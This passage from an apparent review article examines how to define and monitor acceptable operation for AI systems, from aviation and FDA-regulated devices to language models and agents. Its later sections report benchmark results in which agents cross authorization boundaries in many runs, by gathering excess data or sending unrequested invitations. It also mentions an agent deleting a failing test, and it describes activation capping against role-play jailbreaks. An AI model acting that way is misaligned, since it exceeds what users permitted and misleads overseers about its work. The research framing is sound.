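2. They assume that an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, so they halve this to 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.
3. The model examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign. The system confirms the sign if the model finds it in at least 6, so it fails if the model misses 7 or more.
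4. If the model misses the sign in each image independently with probability m, the chance of failure is the sum of C(12, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ for k from 7 to 12, where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12.
5. This comes to 2 in 10,000 when m is about 12.4%. Pai sets the limit at 10%, which leaves a margin.

A model that misses one image in ten can therefore be part of a system that misses fewer than one sign in 5,000. Someone who saw only one of these figures might think a 10% miss rate far too lax, or demand impossible accuracy from the model to meet the safety target.

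The result depends on how analysts calculate it. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), whose safety assessment Pai adapts and corrects, used a different formula, allowed a miss rate of 19% and required only five detections. By Pai's formula, a system with those requirements would fail on about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

The twelve images aren't independent, since they show the same sign from the same camera within a few seconds. If one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the model misses it in every image, these signs alone cause 10 failures per 10,000 signs, five times the limit. Yet they add only about 0.1 of a percentage point to the miss rate per image. In the extreme case, the model finds each sign either in all twelve images or in none. With a 10% miss rate per image, the system then misses one sign in ten, 500 times the limit.

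Pai acknowledges the dependence and argues that engineers can still use the formula to set the requirements, but must test the system on realistic sequences of images to show that it meets them. This is reasonable, but it means that a miss rate of 10% per image provides little assurance by itself. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, engineers would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. Even for the rate per image, Pai estimates that they need at least 26,393 independent images to make it very likely that the measured rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the true one.

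An engineer can change a derived limit only by changing something in the calculation. A second camera might justify a higher miss rate, and an airport with more signs might require a lower one. Pai also notes that the limit assumes a stable mix of inputs. However, the allowed accident rate that the calculation starts from, 1 in 1,000 flight hours, comes from regulators' judgement of how serious a minor failure is.

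### A change plan agreed with the FDA

In the US, the manufacturer of a medical device generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for developers who want to retrain their models often. A December 2022 law therefore allows the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

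FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA prefers a small number of specific changes, such as retraining on more data from the same kind of patient or accepting images from a new make of scanner.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
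- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

FDA replaced this guidance with a new edition in August 2025. The new edition has the same three parts, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that violates an authorized plan is generally breaking the law.

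One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient is becoming unstable. To retrain the model to reduce false alarms, the manufacturer must show that false alarms have fallen significantly and that sensitivity, the share of unstable patients the software detects, has not dropped by more than a set margin. The sensitivity requirement is a non-inferiority test. If the original sensitivity is 95%, the margin is 2 points and the new version also scores 95%, the manufacturer needs about 320 unstable patients to show with 95% confidence that the new version's true sensitivity is at least 93%.

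If the update misses its criteria and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and may not release the update. It can't relax the criteria on its own, because changing the plan generally requires a new application. In effect, the manufacturer proposes the limits, but once the FDA has authorized them, the manufacturer needs the FDA's agreement to change them.

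In a second version of the example, the retrained model keeps the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate but can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan covered only the detection of instability and the new claim falls outside the normative limit.

Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update made under the plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and it had to be non-inferior to the previous version for subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training data and the final test.

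### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the provider defined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment.

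The exemption resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act doesn't specify how precisely the provider must define the changes. "We will retrain the model every year" is a planned change, but it sets no limit on how the model may behave afterwards. A stricter entry would add that the provider won't release a version whose sensitivity is below 93%. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the EU's separate regulation on medical devices has no directly equivalent concept, so a manufacturer may struggle to tell which changes trigger which review. The paper treats the FDA's plan as the most developed approach available.

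### When the baseline moves

A limit can loosen even when the tolerance stays the same, because the baseline can get worse. Suppose a model's error rate starts at 10% and rises by 3 percentage points a year, and the operator tolerates a rise of 5 points. If the operator keeps the original baseline, the error rate passes the 15% limit in the second year. If the operator resets the baseline every January to the past year's result, each measured rise is only 3 points, so there is no alarm even when the error rate reaches 25% after five years.

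Monitoring the inputs has the same problem. Suppose a bank starts with a 50/50 split between two bins, and 2% of all its borrowers move from the second bin to the first every month. The PSI measured against the previous month never exceeds about 0.002, but the PSI measured against the original borrowers passes 0.1 in the eighth month and 0.25 in the twelfth, when the split is 74/26.

Repeated updates can do this even if every update passes a test. Here is a device whose sensitivity falls by 1.5 points each time:

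| Version | Sensitivity | Within 2 points of the previous version? | Within 2 points of the original? | At least 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | – | – | Yes |
| First update | 93.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second update | 92% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third update | 90.5% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fourth update | 89% | Yes | No | No |

The FDA's 2024 guidance recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the last version, which would stop the second update in the table. Fibresolve's targets for overall performance are also fixed, but its subgroup results were compared only with the previous version. If every later update used the same comparison, results for a small group could decline gradually without any update failing.

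US law also prevents the baseline from shifting from one product to another without review. Many manufacturers get permission to sell a device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorized before any changes were made under the plan. A modified version can serve as the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

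### What a fixed reference costs

A frozen reference can keep triggering alarms about a change that turned out to be harmless. Suppose the bank's split settles at 74/26 and later repayments show that the scorecard still works. A PSI based on the original borrowers will then be above 0.25 every month, and staff will probably learn to ignore it.

Old test data become less relevant as a hospital's scanners and patients change. Developers who reuse one test set many times may also start fitting the model to it. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this, and how they will add newer data or replace older data to reflect current patients and medical practice.

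A manufacturer can reconcile these aims by keeping the original model and testing it alongside the new one on the same recent cases, so that a change in case difficulty doesn't distort the comparison. But both models may perform worse than the original did at launch. If the original's sensitivity has fallen from 95% at launch to 86% on current patients, an update with 87% sensitivity is an improvement but may still be unfit for use.

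A fixed floor, such as a sensitivity of at least 90%, would reject that update. But it would also let a model fall from 99% to 91% without anyone having to act. And if the hospital starts admitting patients who are harder to diagnose, the model may fall below 90% while still doing better than the doctors would without it. Taking it out of service could then harm patients.

An operator can set a minimum and also compare the model with the original reference, replacing that reference only after checking recent labelled cases and recording the total change since launch. The operator has to look for slow decline deliberately, because incident reports may not reveal it. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after it reaches the market, notes that gradual deterioration isn't a reportable event, so the FDA's adverse event database can't capture it.

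## Can a general-purpose language model have an operating envelope?

The scorecards, landing systems and medical devices described so far each do one job. A language model generates text by predicting one token at a time, and the same model can write code, translate a letter or answer a question about a drug. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) quotes a definition of such models as models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. All three definitions of normal operation are harder to apply to these models than to systems that do one job.

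The statistical definition needs reference data. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), general-purpose models learn patterns from large amounts of data, usually taken from the internet. The companies that train the models seldom publish this data, so an operator usually can't compare a new prompt with it. Even an operator with full access might not learn much from the comparison, because almost any prompt resembles something on the internet. A question about the dose of a drug approved last week looks like thousands of older questions about doses, but the model may have no information about that drug.

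The tolerance-based definition needs a way to score answers. Scoring is easier when there is one right answer, such as the label for a photograph of a stop sign. But a contract has many acceptable summaries, and two lawyers may disagree about whether a summary that omits a late-payment clause is wrong.

The normative definition requires a statement of what the model is for, but providers sell general-purpose models for uses that nobody has listed. One person may ask about taxes, a poem and a rash in the same conversation.

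### Requests outside a narrow application

A company that builds a narrow product on a language model can make its own list of uses. A bank's chatbot might check balances and report lost cards. Engineers call the purpose of each request its intent, and a request whose intent isn't on the list, such as one for a recipe, is out of scope. (The bank chooses this scope. It differs from the model scope, since the model may well give good recipes.)

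CLINC150 is a public dataset for testing this, with short requests covering 150 intents in ten domains, plus requests that match none of them. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, draw a statistical boundary around the known intents. A small language model converts each request into 384 numbers. Their method then sorts the training requests for each intent into two clusters and gives each cluster a radius

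r = μ + λσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between the cluster's centre and its members. The detector accepts a new request if it falls inside at least one cluster.

For CLINC150, Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.5. If the distances follow a normal distribution, about 31% of the requests used to build a cluster lie outside its boundary, although other clusters may cover some of them. This boundary is much tighter than a control chart's three standard deviations.

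Xu and colleagues report better detection than seven earlier methods, but every method's F1 for out-of-scope requests fell as the number of known intents grew. They attribute the fall to growing overlap in meaning between known and unknown requests. Part of it may instead come from the mix of test requests, because F1 depends on how common out-of-scope requests are. Such tests usually take their out-of-scope requests from the intents left out of training, so adding known intents makes out-of-scope requests rarer. A detector that always rejects 90% of out-of-scope requests and 10% of in-scope requests has an F1 of 93% when three quarters of requests are out of scope, but 82% when one quarter are.

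A large language model can do the same job without training examples, because the operator can list the intents in the prompt. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 this way on 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope requests from CLINC150. They compared it with RoBERTa, a much smaller model that they trained on labelled requests, including some out-of-scope ones. The third row below is calculated from their published scores.

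| | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope requests given the right intent | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Out-of-scope requests rejected | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| In-scope requests wrongly rejected | about 0.2% | about 3.5% |
| Median response time | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |

Claude, the large model, catches many more out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa, but it also rejects about 14 times as many valid ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests were out of scope, RoBERTa would reject 58 of them and about 24 valid requests, while Claude would reject 86 of them and about 350 valid requests. Rodrigues and Vas conclude that Claude is far better at abstaining, but their comparison doesn't show how many out-of-scope requests RoBERTa would catch with a stricter threshold that rejected as many valid requests as Claude does.

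The large model's clearer advantage is that its operator can change the list. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents between two imaginary apps and trained RoBERTa only on the first. RoBERTa scored 96.8% on the first app and 0% on the second, since it can output only the labels it was trained on. Claude scored about 94% on both when given each app's list. An operator can write this kind of envelope as a few lines of text and revise it the same day, though the model won't always apply it correctly.

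### How much do answers vary when nothing has changed?

To use a tolerance, an operator has to know how much a model's answers vary when nothing has changed. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) gave two models the same prompts 20 or 30 times each. The prompts ranged from loose requests for advice to translations with strict length rules.

She mainly varied temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. At 0 the model should always pick the most likely token, so one might expect identical answers. The table gives the number of different answers as a share of all runs.

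| | gpt-4o-mini | llama3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, temperature 0 | 24% | 9% |
| Slightly reworded prompts, temperature 0 | 57% | 27% |
| Same prompt, temperature 0.7 | 99% | 99% |

Some of the variation at temperature 0 can come from the computers that run the model. They round results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, which occasionally reverses the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Every later token may then differ too. Nicholson ran llama3.1-8b with her own settings and a fixed seed, but reached gpt-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, where she couldn't control how the servers grouped requests. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the model from that of the service.

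Nicholson treats these shares as roughly the chance that a second call gives a different answer, but the two can differ widely. For example, seven different answers in 30 runs is a share of 23%. Two randomly chosen runs would differ 37% of the time if one answer appears 24 times and the other six appear once each, and 89% of the time if all seven are about equally common.

The measurements also cover only wording. Her other main measure is the number of distinct words that two answers share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If two answers each contain 100 distinct words and differ only because one says 5 mg and the other 50 mg, their similarity is 99/101, or about 98%. Two correct answers in different words can score much lower. The results from two small, older models show that identical settings don't guarantee identical text, but not how often the answers become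 wrong.

An operator who ignores this variation will mistake it for drift. Suppose a model passes each of 100 test items 90% of the time, and the operator runs every item once before and once after an update that changes nothing. About nine items will pass the first time and fail the second, which looks like nine new faults, and about nine others will seem to have been fixed. Running each item many times before the update gives the operator a pass rate to compare with. The original risk R₀ in the tolerance rule then becomes an average over the model's possible answers as well as its inputs.

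The operator still has to decide how much variation to accept. Nicholson discusses a "variance budget", an idea she takes from Khatchadourian and Franco, who proposed letting figures in financial text vary by up to 5% either way. A budget for the wording of poems could be far larger.

### Contracts for model updates

Under an FDA change plan, the manufacturer that retrains a device also has to test it. The provider of a hosted language model, however, can change the model or its servers while keeping the same name, so the operator may not know about the change. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. This doesn't necessarily mean that the code got worse, since extra text around working code also stops it from running. The paper also cites Anthropic's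 account of three faults in 2025, which included routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to one model.

Chishti and colleagues propose that operators write "production contracts", which work as follows:

1. The operator writes measurable rules for how the model must behave in one application.
2. The operator groups test prompts by the kind of risk a failure would create, runs each several times, and records the model's name and the date.
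3. For each group, the operator compares the result with a threshold.
4. If a result crosses its threshold, the operator holds back the update and reviews it. The remedies include rewriting the prompt, changing the surrounding software and switching to a fallback, followed by another round of tests.

Their example is an assistant that writes code for a company's servers:

| Risk category | Requirement |
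|---|---|
| Code that uses a database | More than 95% of tests passed, plus some mandatory tests |
| Output in JSON, a strict format that other programs read | 100% valid |
| Security of generated code | No violations |

Separate thresholds keep a good average from hiding a failure in one category, such as JSON output that other programs can't read.

The percentages mean little without the number of tests. Suppose the database category has 8 prompts with 5 runs each, and the runs are independent. More than 95% then means at most one failure in 40. A model with a true pass rate of 98% would fail about 19% of the time, while one with a true rate of 90% would pass about 8% of the time. Unlike most thresholds, the 100% rule becomes harder to pass with more testing. If 99.9% of a model's outputs are valid, it has a 96% chance of passing 40 tests but only a 37% chance of passing 1,000.

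Chishti and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by intuition, and they list how to set them as an open problem. In a small trial, they wrote 25 prompts and ran each three to five times by hand on seven Claude models. Database and login code stayed stable between models, but structured output changed more. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt required Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data.

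In one case, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. One suggested explanation is that the provider made an unannounced change, but with so few runs, ordinary variation explains the result just as well.

The contract is most useful when the provider offers a new version under a new name, because the operator can keep the old one until the new one passes the tests. It can't block a silent update, so the operator can only repeat the tests regularly and switch to something else once they fail. By then, users may already have received bad answers.

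### An ODD for each use

A contract sets limits for one application, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should use the model for that purpose. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes answering this with an operational design domain, the tool that car makers use. Her taxonomy has five categories:

- Application or domain, with 17 examples such as law, human health and finance.
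- Users and agents, including the people who use the system, the people it makes decisions about, and anyone who labels data or checks outputs.
- Vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data or the interface.
- Protected characteristics, such as age, disability, language and race.
- Assets that need protection, such as data, equipment and money.

Assessors choose one application and go through the other categories, looking for hazards that arise from combinations of entries. They rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood, add safeguards, and repeat until the remaining risk is acceptable. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data under-represent some groups. This hazard combines entries for human health, end users, training data and race, and could lead to a missed cancer.

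A general-purpose language model has no single use, which Khlaaf regards as a reason to define an operating envelope rather than an objection to doing so. She argues that assessing a model for every conceivable task is intractable, and points out that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, never a "generic" vehicle. A language model used in several fields would need a separate assessment for each.

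This is convincing for a hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters. It works less well for a public chatbot, whose users choose the task. The company could assess the most common uses, but then it would have to leave the rest unassessed or block them. Blocking them requires a detector for out-of-scope requests, with the errors described above. (If the model can also act, the company has to decide which data and tools it may use, too.)

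Assessing even one use takes a lot of work. The taxonomy lists eight main roles for people, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which makes 1,064 combinations before the assessors consider the vector. Someone has to decide which combinations are relevant, though most will not be.

The taxonomy is also more useful for finding hazards than for running a monitor. A landing system can compare its altitude with a limit, but there is no such reading for "human health". The hospital would have to add conditions that software or staff can check, such as an adult patient, notes in English, and a doctor's signature on every letter. The method also needs the likelihood of each hazard to rank them, but Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate it.

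No one seems to have published an application of this taxonomy to a deployed general-purpose model, although a company may have applied it privately. The paper's three sample hazards involve the skin-cancer classifier, a software fault in a self-driving car, and the mental health of people who label toxic data. None is a complete ODD for one use of a language model.

### What practitioners told NIST

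NIST has collected evidence on how organisations monitor AI systems after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. Workshop participants included staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts.

Participants were still asking basic questions about drift, such as how to tell when a model has become stale and whether anyone had established a performance baseline. They wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Baselines and thresholds are both harder to set without good reference answers, and the papers describe labels from real use as often late, expensive or unavailable. One participant said that people ignore the uncertainty in their monitoring results, which is the mistake in the example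 with nine apparent faults.

Participants also asked how operators affect the measurement of drift when they act quickly on what they find. If an operator rewrites the prompt after every bad week, for example, the results reflect both the model's changes and the operator's.

Participants said that there were no trusted standards for monitoring and that it was often unclear what to measure. Some wanted common tools but found that each application calculates its metrics differently. This supports Khlaaf's view that assessment has to start from a particular use, but it also means that every operator may have to build its own monitor. Some organisations also have no plan for responding when a monitor finds an anomaly.

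Rao and colleagues write that shared terminology is still at an early stage. One paper they reviewed found that international standards and the EU AI Act don't agree on what an AI system is. Others noted that "AI incident" has no clear definition and that each incident database uses its own criteria. Two companies could therefore report different numbers of incidents for the same events.

Another obstacle is that a provider may not know how its customers use a model, and the customers may not know what the provider changed. Sharing complete logs would help both, but the logs may contain private conversations.

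This evidence is qualitative. It shows which problems practitioners raised, but not how many organisations have them or how much harm they cause. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, so the comments predate the latest models.

### A normal range inside the model

The methods so far depend on a particular application. Another approach, which can be used for any task, is to measure the model's usual internal state and restrict departures from it. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used activations to find a direction that separates a model's usual helpful manner from its behaviour when it plays a character.

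Researchers had three models answer the same questions normally and while playing 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a demon. For each model, they subtracted the average activations during full role-play from the average during normal answers. They call the direction of this difference the Assistant Axis. A response's position along the axis measures how closely the model's state resembles its usual one.

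To restrict departures, they set a floor τ and changed the activations h at several layers while the model was writing:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The direction v is scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it. If the floor is 5, the formula moves a position of 3 up to 5 and leaves a position of 7 unchanged. This method changes the state that produces an answer, unlike a monitor that rejects the answer.

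Lu and colleagues set the floor from the positions of 912,000 responses, both normal answers and role-play. They tried several percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. That percentile is also roughly the average position of the model's normal answers, so perhaps half of them fall below the floor and get adjusted.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on 1,100 prompts containing instructions to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. The rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no loss across four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without the method, such prompts had succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed after the reduction. The researchers also used these tests to choose the floor and the layers, so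 the result is probably somewhat optimistic.

The axis also shows which conversations move a model away from its usual state. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed close to that state when helping with code or writing, but moved away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis.

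Users sometimes want a model to depart from its usual state. Requests to write in a particular voice also moved the models away from it, and none of the four tests measures creative writing. Distance from the usual state is only moderately correlated with harm (0.39 to 0.52). Playing an angel and playing a demon moved a model about equally far, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon. OOD scores for images have the same weakness.

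The choice of reference data also matters. Lu and colleagues used English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B, one of the models Lu and colleagues had used. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.97 between two separate English runs, 0.91 between Spanish and English, and only 0.38 between Swahili and English.

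In all 30 other languages, the model's average state during normal answers was below the English floor. The method would therefore adjust normal answers in all these languages, and would tend to change the answers most in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues suggest setting a separate floor for each language.

A separate floor would stop the method from treating ordinary Swahili answers as abnormal, but it might treat a real weakness as normal. Earlier research found that models comply with harmful requests more often in languages with less training text. When Yoo and colleagues pushed the model strongly towards its assistant state in nine languages, its rate of harmful help on one set of role-play prompts fell from 51% to 23%. So some of the English floor's adjustments to Swahili answers may be justified. Yoo and colleagues didn't apply the floor itself in other languages,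 so its effect there on safety and the quality of ordinary answers is unknown.

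## How is acceptable behaviour defined for an agent that acts?

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a payment system. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next action. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent can send a bad email before anyone has read it.

The envelope for an agent has to cover each action it takes, as well as the input and the output. One harmless request can lead to many different actions. An agent with ten tools that takes five steps can use them in 100,000 different sequences. An acceptable final result can also follow from unacceptable actions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, give the example of a coding assistant that fixes a bug in private software. The finished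 code may work and the closing message may look fine, even though the assistant deleted a failing test or sent private code to an outside service.

### The authorization boundary

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, define an authorization boundary as the set of operations that an agent may carry out for a particular request:

B = (D, T, S, H)

- D is the data the agent may read.
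- T is the tools it may use.
- S is the scope of the task, including whom and what it may affect.
- H is how long it may continue. An agent with a one-off task, for example, shouldn't schedule its own follow-up for next week.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The contact record that comes with the request contains everything the agent needs. One agent uses only that record. Another also looks through private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The second email may well be better, but the user's request for a draft didn't authorize a search of someone else's mail.

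Cao and colleagues call it authorization drift when an agent crosses the boundary while pursuing the user's goal, without anyone instructing it to. A run counts as drifting if the agent crosses even once. Attacks that plant instructions for the agent to find are a separate problem.

Under one definition, an action may be out of bounds if it breaks an explicit ban. Even without a ban, it may be out of bounds if it uses data for a purpose incompatible with the task, collects more data than the task needs, or is a risky step that a reasonable professional would confirm first. This definition is normative, like a self-driving car's operational design domain (ODD), but part of it rests on professional norms that the agent has to infer.

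### A test with a shortcut in every task

To measure drift, Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks in seven areas, including finance, security and office work. An agent can complete each task by permitted means with some effort, but it also has tempting shortcuts that are forbidden.

In one task, the user wants a poll to choose a meeting time, so the agent has to create one, check that at least four people have voted, and close it. The agent also has tools for looking up the voters' profiles and sending calendar invitations, but the task's designers ruled out using them. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the poll, then sent the invitations anyway and openly listed them among its actions.

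A program records a crossing whenever an action matches one on a list of forbidden actions. A language model separately judges whether the agent finished the task. It receives a record with the crossings removed, so the agent can't earn credit for unauthorized extra actions.

The evaluation covered 13 models and 25,207 runs. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Task completed | Boundary crossed | Completed without crossing |
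|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Across the 13 models, those that complete more tasks tend to cross the boundary more often (correlation 0.86). Ministral-3-14B has the best score in the last column, although several models complete more tasks and several cross the boundary less often.

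The crossings were mostly unnecessary. When eight of the models attempted every task up to four times each, at least one run was completed without a crossing on 86% of tasks. Models completed another 5% of tasks only in runs with a crossing. Crossing didn't help Claude finish either, as it completed about 92% of the runs in which it crossed the boundary and about 93% of the others (calculated from the table). The judge checked only whether the agent had done the core task, so the extra data may still have improved some of Claude's work.

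Rerunning a task doesn't help much. For the three models that crossed in more than half of their runs, a task that produced one crossing produced crossings in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. The most common crossing was collecting too much data, usually in the first half of a run. Later in a run, agents tended to widen the task or keep working past its end. Cao and colleagues therefore suggest limiting data access early in a run and checking later whether the task is already complete.

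### Low drift can mean low activity

Llama-4-Maverick crossed the boundary in only 2.9% of runs, but it completed only 26.9% of tasks. Even in the runs where it stayed inside the boundary, it completed the task about 26% of the time. The crossing rate should be read alongside the completion rate, because an agent that does nothing would never cross the boundary.

The few runs in which Llama-4-Maverick crossed support this explanation. By the same arithmetic, it completed the task in roughly 60% of them, so it seems to have crossed mainly when it was making progress.

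Cao and colleagues found the same effect when they changed the software around the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's crossing rate fell from 60.5% to 7.7% with a framework that separates planning from execution, but its completion rate also fell, from 92.5% to 24.4%. The share of tasks completed without a crossing reveals this trade-off, much as availability cost does for a runtime monitor.

### What the percentages don't measure

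The benchmark is a stress test with a temptation in every task, and Cao and colleagues say it doesn't estimate how often agents drift in ordinary use. To pass the automatic check, a task had to produce crossings in at least two of eight trial runs, and tasks that kept failing went to a person for review. The rate in ordinary use depends partly on how many tasks contain a comparable shortcut, which the benchmark doesn't measure. If 2% of an operator's tasks contained one, and Claude crossed in 57.1% of those and never otherwise, it would cross in about 1.1% of all runs. If half the tasks contained one, it would cross in about 29%.

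The selection may also have affected the comparison between models. The trial runs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Llama-3.3-70B, which were later tested on the selected tasks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has the highest crossing rate of all 13 models, which may be partly because its crossings in the trial runs led to some tasks being kept.

Some of the tasks are faulty. One person audited 20 randomly chosen tasks and found the permitted path feasible in 14 (70%). The success criteria were also valid in 14, and 12 tasks passed all five audit checks. Because the sample is small, the true share of tasks with a feasible path could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If the permitted path doesn't work, crossing may be the only way to finish, so it is poor evidence that the agent overreached. Clean completions on 86% of tasks suggest that most tasks are possible, but that figure depends on the success criteria, which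 the audit sometimes found wrong.

People could also disagree about where the boundary lies. The user who wanted a meeting poll never banned calendar invitations, and asked for a follow-up that suited the team's "usual communication style". Some users would welcome the invitations and others would be annoyed. The benchmark settles such questions with a fixed list drafted by a language model. The list can be too short, in which case the benchmark does not record oversteps that nobody anticipated.

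### Why common behaviour can't be the standard

Cao and colleagues' results have an implication for statistical monitoring, which they don't discuss. Suppose an operator recorded 1,000 runs like Claude's and defined normal behaviour as whatever resembled them. About 571 of the runs would contain a crossing, and only 399 would be both successful and compliant. A monitor trained on these records would treat reading extra data as normal, and might even flag an agent for stopping when the task was done.

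The operator could first remove the runs with crossings, but deciding which runs contain crossings requires a boundary that doesn't come from the data.

In ordinary use, unauthorized actions may be rare enough for a statistical monitor to flag some of them, but their rarity isn't what makes them unacceptable. An agent that closes an account once a year at the owner's request is doing something very unusual but fully authorized. So frequency can't define acceptable behaviour for an agent, although a sudden rise in mailbox searches would be worth investigating.

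### Contracts with hard and soft rules

Several groups have tried to combine permissions with tolerances. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) divides an agent's rules into hard ones, which the agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break briefly. For an email agent, a hard rule might forbid reading other people's mail, and a soft rule might keep drafts under 200 words. These contracts apply to every step while the agent is working, whereas operators use production contracts to test model updates.

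A contract has three numbers, p, δ and k. An agent satisfies it if both of these hold:

- With probability at least p, it breaks no hard rule during the whole session.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it obeys falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to that level within k steps.

The first condition is harder to meet in longer sessions, just as a requirement of 100% valid output is harder to meet with more tests.

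The second condition lets an agent break soft rules persistently. With ten soft rules and δ = 0.2, an agent can break two of them all session because its compliance never falls below 80%. If k is 3, it can also break five rules for three steps, recover for one step, and repeat this indefinitely. An operator who cares about a particular soft rule would also need to limit how often the agent breaks it.

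Bhardwaj and colleagues also define a drift score that mixes the definitions:

drift = 0.6 × (weighted share of rules broken) + 0.4 × (difference from reference behaviour)

The second part compares the agent's recent mix of actions with that of a reference session, using a measure that is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The default weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

An agent can get a low drift score by copying bad behaviour in the reference session. Suppose that in the reference session an agent read contact records and a manager's mailbox equally often. A new agent that reads only contact records differs from the reference by 0.31, so its drift score is 0.12 even if it breaks no rules. An agent that copies the reference exactly scores 0 if no rule mentions mailboxes. If one of ten equally weighted rules forbids reading the mailbox, the copying agent scores 0.06,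 half the score of the agent that broke no rules. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit this problem by requiring a compliant reference session and by treating any broken hard rule as a breach whatever the score, but both safeguards depend on someone having written the right rules.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of these contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that systems without contracts missed. This is evidence that the software can find broken rules, but not that the rules describe acceptable behaviour.

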